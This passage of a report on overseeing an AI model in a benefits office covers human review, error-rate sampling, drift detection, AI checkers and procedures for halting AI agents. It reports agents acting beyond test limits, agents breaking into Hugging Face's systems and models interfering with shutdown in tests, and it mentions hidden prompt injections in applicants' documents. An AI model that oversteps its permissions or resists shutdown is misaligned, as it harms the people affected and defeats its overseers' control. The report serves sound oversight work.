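If a caseworker decides before she sees the model's proposal, it cannot influence her first judgement. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case first partly countered the influence of the machine's answer, though they liked the system less. This office doesn't have enough caseworkers to work that way. Deciding every case by hand first would take 43 more caseworkers and remove the reason for buying the model. Doing so only for the 600 refusals would still take 7,200 minutes a day, which is more time than 16 caseworkers have.

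Adding a second reader would take fewer staff, about 14 more caseworkers to check every proposal or four to five to check only refusals. If the second reader caught 60% of the 16 errors that the first one missed, about six would remain. But she sees the same misleading summary, so she will tend to miss the same errors. This effect can be large. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%.

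The office could also give caseworkers fewer but harder cases. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of single commands, which suggests that people look harder at more substantial requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways of asking for approval and finds that only screening by risk is claimed to combine high security with little fatigue, but it found no product that used this method. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated screening systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

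The benefits office could use the successor model that failed its replacement test to screen applications for closer review. It disagreed with the old model on 29 of the 500 cases, including seven of the old model's ten errors. If the office ran both models on every application, they would disagree on about 116 a day, including 28 of the 40 wrong proposals. Caseworkers could decide those 116 by hand, without seeing either model's proposal, and still have about two and a half minutes for each of the others.

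| Remedy | Extra caseworkers | Errors that still get through each day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-minute review | None beyond the sixteenth | 16 | Attention fades |
| Decide every case first | 43 | Depends on caseworkers' own accuracy | The model saves no time |
| Second reader for every proposal | About 14 | 6 at best | Both readers miss the same errors |
| Decide by hand where two models disagree | None beyond the sixteenth | 5 to 10 | Both models can be wrong together |

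The last row assumes that caseworkers correct the 28 errors by hand and catch between 20% and 60% of the other 12. The figures leave out correct proposals that caseworkers wrongly reject, and seven errors out of ten is a small sample, so the office should repeat the comparison on more cases before it relies on the screen. It should also plant errors among the proposals the models agree on, because a caseworker who knows that two models gave the same answer has even less reason to open the attachments.

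## Monitoring results continuously

If the model's error rate rose from 2% to 5%, a caseworker would see about six wrong proposals a day instead of two or three, and she might well think it was just a bad day. To detect the change, someone has to count errors across the office and compare the count with a limit chosen in advance.

### What to watch

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published as AI 800-4, divide monitoring into six categories. For the benefits office they would look roughly like this:

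| Category | Question | What the office could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of wrong proposals, overall and by group |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Failed requests, slow replies, applications missing from the log |
| Human factors | Can people understand it, and is its output good? | Overrides, catch rate on planted errors, minutes per review |
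| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Instructions to the model hidden in applicants' documents |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Log retention, reviewers' training, uses outside the stated purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it do people good? | Refusals by district, applicants who give up, rent arrears after refusals |

The categories come from 87 papers and from three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers by category and type of problem. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, or 216 in total, but the report gives a total of over 250. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings. The study is therefore a good list of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. It also includes no recommended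 sample size or alarm limit.

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps (neglected areas) from barriers (known obstacles). The gaps include a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and of agreed baselines and thresholds. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, so researchers may have neglected them. The barriers include missing *ground truth* (known correct answers to compare the outputs with), logs scattered across several systems, and the difficulty of detecting drift.

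Scattered logs are the easiest of these for the benefits office to fix. The case software records the application and the caseworker's decision, the log of API calls records the proposal and the model version, and the payment system records the payment. Unless all three use the same case number, nobody can trace a wrong payment back to a proposal. The office should also compare the totals every evening. If the case software counts 2,000 applications and the log only 1,970 proposals, 30 cases are missing from the log, and they may be the ones that caused an error.

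Missing ground truth is harder to deal with, because no office system records whether a proposal was right. Many organisations have not yet planned for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

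### Drift, late outcomes and refused applicants

Drift can start when the inputs change. If a large local employer closes, the office suddenly receives many applications with redundancy payments, which the model may handle badly. Drift can also start when the correct decision changes. If parliament raises the income limit, the office should approve an application in April that it should have refused in March, although the applications look no different. The error rate can also rise if the provider changes the model without announcing it.

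Software can compare this week's applications and proposals with last month's without needing the correct answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a shift in a model's outputs does not by itself prove that its performance has fallen. For example, an increase in refusals after an employer closes may be correct.

Missing a real decline is worse than raising a false alarm. In one simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive results that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that ran without correct answers to check against gave a reliable signal. These monitors tested 22 features at every step, so a few alerts appeared by chance even when nothing had changed.

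Another approach estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence. It works only while that confidence matches how often the model is right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when the relation between inputs and right answers changes, such estimates are typically too high. For example, if a rule change alters a limit, a model that still applies the old one is as confident as before, even though more of its answers are wrong.

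Waiting for real outcomes avoids these problems but takes too long. In the same drift simulation, an alarm based on correct answers sounded soon after the decline when those answers arrived immediately. When they were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm had not sounded by the end of the simulation. If the benefits office relied on appeals that take three months to decide, the model, at an error rate of 5%, would produce 3,600 extra wrong proposals in that time.

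The office never learns of some errors. A later income check may reveal a benefit that was wrongly awarded, but if the office wrongly refuses one and the applicant doesn't appeal, her file looks the same as that of someone who was never entitled. At the normal error rate of 2%, 12 of the 600 refusals proposed each day are wrong, and caseworkers who catch 60% of these let about five through. If one in ten of those people appeals, the office learns of one wrongful refusal every two days. At an error rate of 5% it would learn of about one a day, an increase that is easy to miss among ordinary appeals.

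An office that judges the model by known outcomes will therefore learn mostly about people it paid. It also has to look for errors in its refusals, and it can do that only by deciding some of those applications again.

### From a random sample to an error rate

Each morning the case software picks 200 of the day's 2,000 applications at random. It should pick from the list of applications received, because the model's log leaves out any case that went missing. Every application needs the same chance of selection, so the model will have proposed a refusal in about 60 of the 200. Cases that caseworkers found suspicious are useful for finding faults, but they belong outside this sample because including them would make the error rate look too high.

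A qualified caseworker then decides each application by hand without seeing the model's proposal, because a wrong proposal could mislead her. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The software compares the caseworker's decision with the model's, and a second caseworker settles any disagreement without knowing which answer came from the model. The office should also give the second caseworker a few cases each week in which the first caseworker and the model agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

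Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. In an audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) discarded one of three physicians' labels for a set of 90 responses. That physician had labelled 87.8% of the responses unsafe, against 5.8% in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of them. Benefit rules leave less room for opinion than medicine does, but caseworkers will still disagree on some questions, such as whether two people live as a couple. The office should record those as disputed instead of marking them right or wrong.

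If four of the 200 sampled proposals turn out wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%, so anywhere from 16 to 100 of that day's proposals could be wrong. After 20 working days with the same result, or 80 errors in 4,000 cases, the interval narrows to between 1.6% and 2.5%. The manager can therefore judge how good the model is from the monthly figure, but can use the daily figure only to detect a large change.

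For that warning the office needs a limit. A common rule sets it three standard deviations above the expected number of errors. With a sample of *n* cases and a normal error rate *p*, the limit is

*np* + 3√(*np*(1 − *p*)) = 4 + 3√3.92 ≈ 9.9

The alarm therefore sounds at ten errors. The office has to take the normal rate from a period when it knew the system was working, such as the pilot, and should not raise that rate merely because recent months were worse.

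Somebody must also respond when results breach a limit. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop attendee who found it "unclear" what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly. In the benefits office, the person who enters the day's results should phone the responsible manager or her deputy about any breach that afternoon, and whoever answers must have the right to stop the system.

### How quickly the alarm works

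At an error rate of 2%, a daily sample of 200 will contain ten or more errors by chance on about 0.75% of days. An alarm set at ten errors would therefore go off falsely about once every 134 working days, or about twice a year, which an office can tolerate.

If the rate rises to 5%, the expected number of errors is ten, and the alarm sounds on about 55% of days. It therefore takes an average of 1/0.55, or about 1.8 days, to sound. The model makes 60 extra wrong proposals a day, so about 110 accumulate before the alarm sounds. If caseworkers still catch 60%, around 44 of them become wrong decisions. There is also about a 9% chance that the alarm stays silent for three days.

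The drawback is the cost. The office already decides 30 random cases a day by hand, and the other 170, at nine extra minutes each, would take 1,530 minutes, which means four more caseworkers. It could instead use only the 30 and count errors once a week, in a sample of 150. A limit of seven errors a week gives about as many false alarms as the daily check. This table compares the options when the rate jumps from 2% to 5% at the start of a week:

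| Sample | Extra caseworkers | Alarm at | False alarms a year | Average working days to alarm | Extra wrong proposals by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 a day, counted weekly | None | 7 errors a week | About 2 | 8 | 480 |
| 200 a day | 4 | 10 errors a day | About 2 | 2 | 110 |
| 500 a day | 10 | 20 errors a day | Fewer than 1 | Just over 1 | 70 |

Going from 200 to 500 cases takes six more caseworkers and prevents about 40 wrong proposals each time the error rate jumps, so it is rarely worth it. Going from 30 to 200 prevents about 370. Whether that justifies four salaries depends on how often the rate jumps, which the office can't know in its first year.

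Override counts give an early warning with little extra work. Caseworkers normally reject about 44 proposals a day, rightly or wrongly, and the three-standard-deviation rule sets a limit of 64. If the error rate rose to 5% and caseworkers caught the new errors as often as the old ones, they would reject about 79 proposals a day, and the count would pass the limit on more than nine days in ten. If they caught only 20% of the new errors, it would pass the limit on about one day in eight. Override counts therefore detect obvious faults much better than subtle ones. Real counts will vary more than this calculation assumes, because caseworkers differ in how readily they reject a proposal.

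A gradual rise in errors is harder to detect than a sudden jump. At an error rate of 3%, the daily check on 200 cases takes about 12 working days to set off an alarm. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend charts that add up small departures over time, which medical researchers have used to monitor surgery. The office could keep a running total, adding each day's errors minus five and resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. Five days with 7, 8, 7, 8 and 7 errors would never set off the daily alarm, but they would raise the running total from zero to 12. The office can choose a limit for the total by testing it on past months when the model was working normally and counting the false alarms.

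### What the average hides

Suppose that self-employed carers make up 5% of applicants, or 100 a day, and that the model starts to misread a new form they have to submit. Its error rate for them rises from 2% to 12%. The overall rate becomes

0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.5%

The daily sample contains only about ten of these carers, and the expected number of errors in the sample rises from four to five. The alarm would sound on 3% of days, so the office would wait an average of 33 working days for it, during which the carers would receive about 330 extra wrong proposals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes the same danger in medicine, where a system's overall accuracy can stay stable while it does worse for certain ethnic groups.

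Enlarging the general sample would be inefficient, because 95% of the added cases would concern other people. The office can sample carers separately instead. If it checks 20 carers a day, ten more than the general sample already includes, it has 100 cases a week and expects two errors. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, the alarm sounds at seven errors. At an error rate of 12%, it would sound after the first full week 96% of the time, by which point the carers would have received about 50 extra wrong proposals. The ten extra checks would take 90 minutes a day.

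Carers are now overrepresented among the checked cases, so the office has to allow for that when it calculates the overall error rate. It should calculate each group's error rate and weight it by the group's share of applicants, as in the formula above. Dividing all errors by all checked cases would give about 3.0% instead of 2.5%.

Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. The weekly check gives about one false alarm in five years for one group, but about two a year for ten groups. The office should therefore choose groups for a reason: a complicated type of income, a recent rule change, or legal protection against discrimination. Results from before launch are not enough to rule a group out, since the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model changed direction between testing and live use. Sampling by group can reveal problems only in groups that someone thought of, so a caseworker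 should also read all the month's errors together and look for anything else they have in common.

### A second model as checker

An AI model could check all 2,000 proposals every day at an affordable price, which could make sampling by hand seem unnecessary. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several current models on 5,003 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, made these judgements for about six US cents. The three language models in the main comparison cost between 29 and 325 times as much, but even the most expensive cost only about $20.

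But the checkers tended to make the same mistakes. On the wrong answers Jev gave with the most confidence, the language models agreed with it 96% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch would expect 50% if the errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single checker, even with ideal settings.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.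 If the office buys a better checker, it may therefore get one that makes more of the same mistakes as its model.

Checkers share a weakness in detecting omissions, which matters particularly for summaries. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight checker designs were good at noticing added or altered facts in medical notes but could hardly distinguish an intact note from the same note with a fact removed. A summary that leaves out an applicant's second income contains this kind of error.

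There is also favourable evidence from *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), in which an AI checker and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 items. But agreement is a weak measure when errors are rare. A checker that approved every proposal in the benefits office would be right 98% of the time and catch no errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of advice on children's health in which AI checkers broadly agreed with physicians on a safety scale, yet passed 89% to 100% of the answers the physicians had rated unsafe.

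Checkers also differ in the direction of their errors. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four checkers were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians on 50 items, though the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other. In the study that discarded a physician's answers, the main checker instead called too many safe answers unsafe.

A known bias can be corrected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening, which for error rates becomes

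true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong proposals and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. Each day it flags 36 wrong proposals and 98 right ones. Together these are 6.7% of all proposals, more than three times the true error rate. The formula corrects this to (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%. But if the office has measured the false-flag rate as 6% when it is really 5%, the formula gives 0.8%, less than half the true error rate.

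Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected checker gives a more precise estimate than people alone for the same amount of human work. By their formula, at an error rate of 2%, the checker must be right about 98% of the time on both correct and incorrect proposals. They tested seven checkers on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat people alone. A small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

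The office should therefore estimate the error rate from the manual sample and use a checker, if at all, as an extra alarm. A sudden rise in flags is a good reason to look at the flagged cases. To find out what the checker misses, the office also has to look at random unflagged cases, and it needs a test set with many known errors, because 200 random proposals contain only about four errors. Those known errors must be found without the checker, or its catch rate will look too high.

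The checker's instructions and version must also stay fixed. In an audit of three commercial note-taking systems, also reported by Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the checker's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If flags rise, the office can rerun the checker on old cases with known answers. If its verdicts on those cases differ from before, the checker has changed. If they are the same, the model or the mix of applications has probably changed, and the manual sample can show whether proposals have become worse.

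### What monitoring costs in money and privacy

For most small offices, a variable sample is better value than 200 manual cases every day. The office can keep the 30 random cases, the override count and the small group samples as its routine, and raise the sample to 200 for a week or two when it has a reason to expect trouble, such as a new benefit rule, a new model version or an unexplained rise in overrides. It can plan overtime for the first two. The office will then be slower to notice a subtle fault that arrives without warning, so an office that can afford the four caseworkers, or whose errors could leave people homeless, should sample 200 every day.

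Monitoring also collects information about people. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy, and Rao and colleagues cite warnings in earlier research that timestamps and activity details can identify a person even in a record without a name. For the monthly report, the office needs the number of errors and their causes, not the applicants' bank statements. It should keep the documents in the case file and put only the case number, the model version, both decisions and the reason for the error in the monitoring record. Checking for ethnic bias is more difficult because the office may not have data on applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The office could use income type, language and district without collecting new data, but they are poor substitutes for ethnicity.

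Monitoring can also intrude on caseworkers' privacy, since a log of how long each review took can show when someone went to the toilet. Several workshop attendees brought up Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If the office used review times or override counts to appraise staff, caseworkers would soon learn which numbers looked good, and the counts could no longer be used to spot problems with the model. The office should report these figures for all staff combined and look at one person's figures only for a stated reason.

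The manual sample adds very little privacy risk for applicants, because a caseworker would have read the application anyway, and only disputed cases and the few weekly rechecks need a second reader. An AI checker run by another company would receive the income, rent and family details of all 2,000 applicants every day.

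## Stopping the system in time

After the benefits office's daily check flags that the error rate has jumped from 2% to 5%, the model keeps making 60 extra wrong proposals a day, or 7.5 an hour over an eight-hour day, until somebody stops it. The responsible manager has to decide in advance what she can stop, how sure she needs to be before stopping it, and who else may act when she is away.

### Five kinds of stop

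A manager who can only run the system or shut it down will hesitate to shut it down, because that leaves most of the day's applicants waiting. If milder stops are available, the manager can more easily order one early.

*Holding outputs* is the mildest way to stop the system. The model still makes proposals and caseworkers still review them, but the case software holds every letter and payment until someone releases it. This suits the benefits office because a wrong decision does little harm before the letter goes out. It would not help with a chatbot that answers applicants directly, since a reply that arrives hours later is useless.

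*Switching off one function* removes the part that is failing. The office might stop the proposals but keep the summaries, or order a partial stop for self-employed applicants.

*Returning the system to advice only* applies to agents. Suppose the office had let the model write to applicants to request missing documents. With this stop, caseworkers would send the letters again, and the model would only suggest when to send one.

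*Revoking access* means cancelling the passwords, keys and permissions that let the system reach files, email or payments. The program may still be running, but it can no longer open or change anything. An office can do this even when the program runs on another company's servers.

*Shutting down* ends the program and all requests to the model, and caseworkers switch to the fallback.

### What keeps going after a stop

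An agent's program passes its model's instructions on to other software, which can carry them out even after the agent is stopped. Once the payment system has accepted an instruction to pay an award, it will make the payment even if the agent has been stopped. Stopping the agent also does not recall an email it has sent. A task it scheduled for midnight will still start then, and a second agent it launched may keep running because it may have its own connection to the model.

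The benefits office has a similar problem even though its model only makes proposals. Caseworkers approve about 1,400 awards a day, or 175 an hour. Suppose the payment system sends them to the bank in one file every evening. If the manager shuts down the model at 3 p.m., seven hours into the working day, about 1,225 awards are already in the file. At an error rate of 5%, with caseworkers catching 60% of the errors, about 25 of those awards are wrong. The bank will pay them that night unless someone also stops the file, and that person probably works in the finance department.

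The office therefore needs a list of every place where instructions wait to be carried out, such as outgoing letters, the payment file and scheduled tasks. For each one, the list should name who can freeze it and the latest time a freeze would still work.

On 20 August 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents that covers how to stop them. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the advice's central demand that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that ending the AI process may not be enough, and it also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication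 with the model.

To stop an agent, an organisation needs to cut both its network connection and its access to the model, because either cut alone can leave part of the agent running. If only the network is cut, the agent cannot send anything to other systems, but if its model runs on the same machine, it can keep planning and resume when the connection returns. If only the model is cut, the agent gets no new instructions, but its program may still finish a list of steps it already has. Neither cut can recall a payment that the bank has accepted.

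Both cuts are quick only if the organisation has prepared for them. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as is practical. If the benefits software logged in under a caseworker's name, cancelling the login would lock her out too. Credentials that expire after an hour also limit what an agent can do if everyone has forgotten about it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises running the agent's software separately from the model service where possible, which makes it easier to cut one off from the other.

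The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. An office whose model only proposes decisions needs less of it, but still needs a way to cut the connection to the provider.

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a shutdown must work even if the model does not comply. The benefits office should build its off switch into the case software and the network, which the model cannot change.

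### How long three organisations took

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The cause was ordinary automated software rather than AI, but the firm had to detect a fault, decide to stop and disconnect the system, as any user of a faulty AI system would. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

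An internal system began sending emails about the error at 8:01 a.m. and had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw many unexpected trades building up in one account. Technology staff then looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market and sent millions of orders. In one attempted repair, they removed new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the fault on those servers too. The SEC found that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

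The loss averaged just over $10 million for each minute of trading, but its final size was not settled when the orders stopped. Knight was left with net positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion in shares it had not meant to sell, and it lost the money on those positions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was well prepared to stop a test but slow to detect the problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting outside the limits of a test between 25 and 28 July 2026. Up to three days passed before general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. The team began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the test runs and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and is now adding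 it.

OpenAI took longer to discover that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places the main events of the intrusion between 11 and 13 July. Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, reports that the attack began on 9 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and responded to an intrusion earlier that week.

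OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company began stopping the relevant tests soon afterwards. It connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the model family involved was shut down, but OpenAI later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

| | Harmful activity began | First alert | Stop |
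|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 1 August, at the 9:30 a.m. opening | 8:01 a.m. that day, in emails nobody acted on | About 45 minutes after the opening |
| AISI, 2026 | 25 July | Morning of 28 July | Within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 11 July, or 9 July by Hugging Face's dates | 19 July | Most work by 23 July, the last version on 29 July |

AISI and OpenAI supplied their own times, and an organisation can make a stop look fast by measuring from the alert, but the harm depends on the whole period from the first wrong action to the last. Responding to the recent incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, similarly warned that detecting problems only afterwards would not be enough.

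The benefits office gets about 110 extra wrong proposals before the alarm, and 7.5 more if stopping the system takes an hour. Reducing that hour to a minute would prevent only about seven, so an office that can already stop within an hour should spend its money on better monitoring. Knight needed a much faster stop because all its faulty trading took place in less than an hour.

### When an alarm justifies a stop

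An alarm may be false, and stopping a healthy model delays applicants for nothing. The manager can compare the expected cost of continuing for another hour with the cost of stopping for that hour. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *e* the extra errors per hour if it is, *c* the cost of each error, and *F* the hourly cost of the fallback. She should stop when

*p* × *e* × *c* > *F*

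For the benefits office, *e* is 7.5 wrong proposals. Suppose that a wrong decision costs €1,000 on average in debts, appeals and repayments. Caseworkers let 40% of wrong proposals through, so each wrong proposal costs €400. During a full stop, 16 caseworkers can decide 560 applications a day by hand, which leaves 180 an hour waiting. If each delay costs €5 in overtime, phone calls and hardship, the fallback costs €900 an hour. The manager should therefore stop when

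*p* > 900 / (7.5 × 400) = 30%

A 30% threshold is lower than many managers would choose. Someone who stops the model whenever the probability that something is wrong is exactly 30% will find nothing wrong seven times out of ten, but waiting for more certainty would have cost no less on average. At 50%, each extra hour of running the model costs an expected €1,500 and saves only €900.

Past alarms give a starting estimate of *p*. The daily check gives about two false alarms a year. If the error rate really jumps once a year, about one alarm in three is real, which is just enough to justify a full stop. If it jumps once every two years, only one alarm in five is real, and the manager needs more evidence, which she can get quickly by reading the ten wrong proposals that set off the alarm. If six of them misread the same form, a real fault is much more likely than if they have nothing in common.

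The manager can hold back letters and payments while someone reads the errors, then decide within a few hours whether to order a full stop. If the hold costs €150 an hour, the same formula justifies it at any probability above 5%, so practically every alarm qualifies. She should keep the hold short, because decisions pile up at 250 an hour and some applicants need the money that week.

The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If caseworkers catch 20% of the new errors instead of 60%, each wrong proposal costs €800 and the threshold falls to 15%. The fallback also becomes more expensive the longer people wait. If its cost rises to €1,800 an hour, the threshold doubles to 60%, though by then the office should know whether the fault is real. The formula also assumes that caseworkers make no more mistakes by hand than the office normally makes with the model.

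The office also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for overtime while applicants bear much of the cost of a wrongful refusal. A manager with a tight budget has a reason to choose a figure well below €1,000, so someone outside her department should approve the figure before the system goes live.

Some faults call for stopping the system whatever the formula gives. An average of €1,000 can include an irreversible eviction, and a manager who foresees one should not wait for a calculation. The duty to suspend a risky system under Article 26 of the AI Act also applies regardless of what the fallback costs.

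### Who may stop the system

Harshil Parikh argues in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that somebody must be able to stop an agent "without a meeting". His company, Checkmarx, builds agents with such controls, so he has a commercial interest, but the benefits office's figures support his argument. If a fault is 50% likely and the manager waits one working day for a committee, the expected cost of the errors is €12,000. Waiting saves €7,200 in fallback costs, so the expected net cost of the delay is €4,800.

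Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC's guidance of May 2026 tells organisations to work out, before they deploy an agent, who can stop it. The guidance text reprinted in New Business adds that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Organisations can easily overlook the incentive. A supervisor who shuts down a model that is working correctly for an hour causes 180 late applications, and everyone knows it was her decision. If she leaves a faulty model running, the harm is spread across many applicants and caseworkers, and may never be traced to her. The office should promise in writing that nobody will be criticised for a stop that met the agreed standard of evidence, even if the alarm was false.

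For the benefits office, the standard might be:

| Stop | Who may order it alone | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hold letters and payments | Any caseworker | Any alarm, or three wrong proposals with the same fault in one day |
| Switch off one function | The shift supervisor | Errors that clearly share a form, a benefit or a type of applicant |
| Return to advice only | The shift supervisor | One action that needed approval and did not have it |
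| Revoke access | The IT officer on duty | One attempt to open or change a record outside the system's permissions |
| Shut down | The responsible manager or her deputy | A real fault more than 30% likely, or a serious fault of unknown extent |

Each person tells the others only after acting. The provider is not in the table because the office must be able to stop the system without its help. Restarting should require more evidence and more people than stopping, since a mistaken restart exposes applicants to the fault again.

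A caseworker who can halt every payment in the office could also cause trouble, deliberately or by accident. The software should record who ordered the hold and alert the manager at once, so she can release it within minutes if there is no good reason for it.

### What the software should stop by itself

An automatic stop is worth building when harm grows faster than people can respond, when the fault shows up in a simple number, and when a false alarm does little damage. Knight's trading met at least the first two conditions. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. According to the SEC, Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so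 it already knew how to build one.

The benefits model normally proposes about 75 refusals an hour. If the mix of applications stays the same, chance would almost never produce more than 110, so the case software could hold all outputs when refusals exceed that number. It could also hold them if a day's payments exceeded a set total, if the provider's replies listed an unfamiliar model version, or if the log contained fewer proposals than applications. A large employer's closure could also push refusals above 110, and the manager would then release the held letters after a quick look.

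A hold is the right automatic response here because it causes little disruption and nobody has to start work on the fallback. A person should usually decide on a full shutdown, since they can read the errors and call in staff. But if an agent can make payments at night, the office should also set the software to revoke its access automatically, because nobody may be there to answer the phone. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running agent experiments during office hours at first, then extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

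The software that counts refusals can also fail, and the office could mistake that failure for a day with few refusals. If the count is missing or more than an hour old, the office should treat that as an alarm and hold the outputs.

### Practising the stop

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. In results it previewed in March, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer.

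These are self-reports, and nobody timed a halt. Some respondents who answered "within 60 minutes" may never have tried, and some who did not know may have a colleague who does. The 56% is therefore not the share of organisations that cannot stop their systems. ISACA also sells training and credentials in AI audit and security, so it benefits from publicising a gap. Still, if the only person who knows the answer is away during an incident, the organisation is little better off than if nobody knew. In the same poll, 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

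A stop drill measures how long the office takes to stop the system. The organiser picks an ordinary working hour and warns only the head of the office and one person in finance. Beforehand, she places 20 archived applications in the process, marked so that she can trace them: five waiting for the model, five waiting for a caseworker's review, five in the outgoing letters and five in the payment file. As a safeguard, the addresses and bank accounts on them belong to the office. She then reports a made-up fault by phone and starts timing. Staff respond as they would to a real fault, which includes cutting off the model.

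| What the organiser checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time until the alarm reaches someone who may shut the system down | 10 minutes |
| Time that person takes to decide | 15 minutes |
| Time from the order to the last request in the log | 5 minutes |
| Outgoing letters and payments | Frozen within the hour, with none of the ten test cases sent |
| Access | Every cancelled key fails when IT staff try it |
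| Unfinished applications | All with a caseworker, including the other ten test cases |
| Fallback | One urgent application decided by hand within the hour |
| Clean-up | A second person confirms that all 20 test cases are gone |

The AI Act does not set pass marks for deployers, so the office has to base them on its own figures. An hour is a reasonable limit here because it allows at most 7.5 extra wrong proposals at an error rate of 5%, but a trading firm would need a limit in seconds.

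Knight's history shows why the test should include the clean-up. In October 2011, the firm used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One trading desk kept using that data by mistake on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved, but the SEC criticised it for not reviewing more broadly whether other systems could send wrong orders. So if a test payment gets through at the benefits office, staff should check every other queue as well as the payment file.

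Each one-hour drill costs about €900 in delayed applications, or €3,600 for four a year. Stopping the system an hour sooner during a real fault saves €2,100, because the errors cost that much more per hour than the fallback. The drills pay for themselves if they bring forward one real stop a year by an hour and three quarters. The office should vary them, for example by declaring the responsible manager unreachable, or by starting late on a Friday when the payment file is about to go out.

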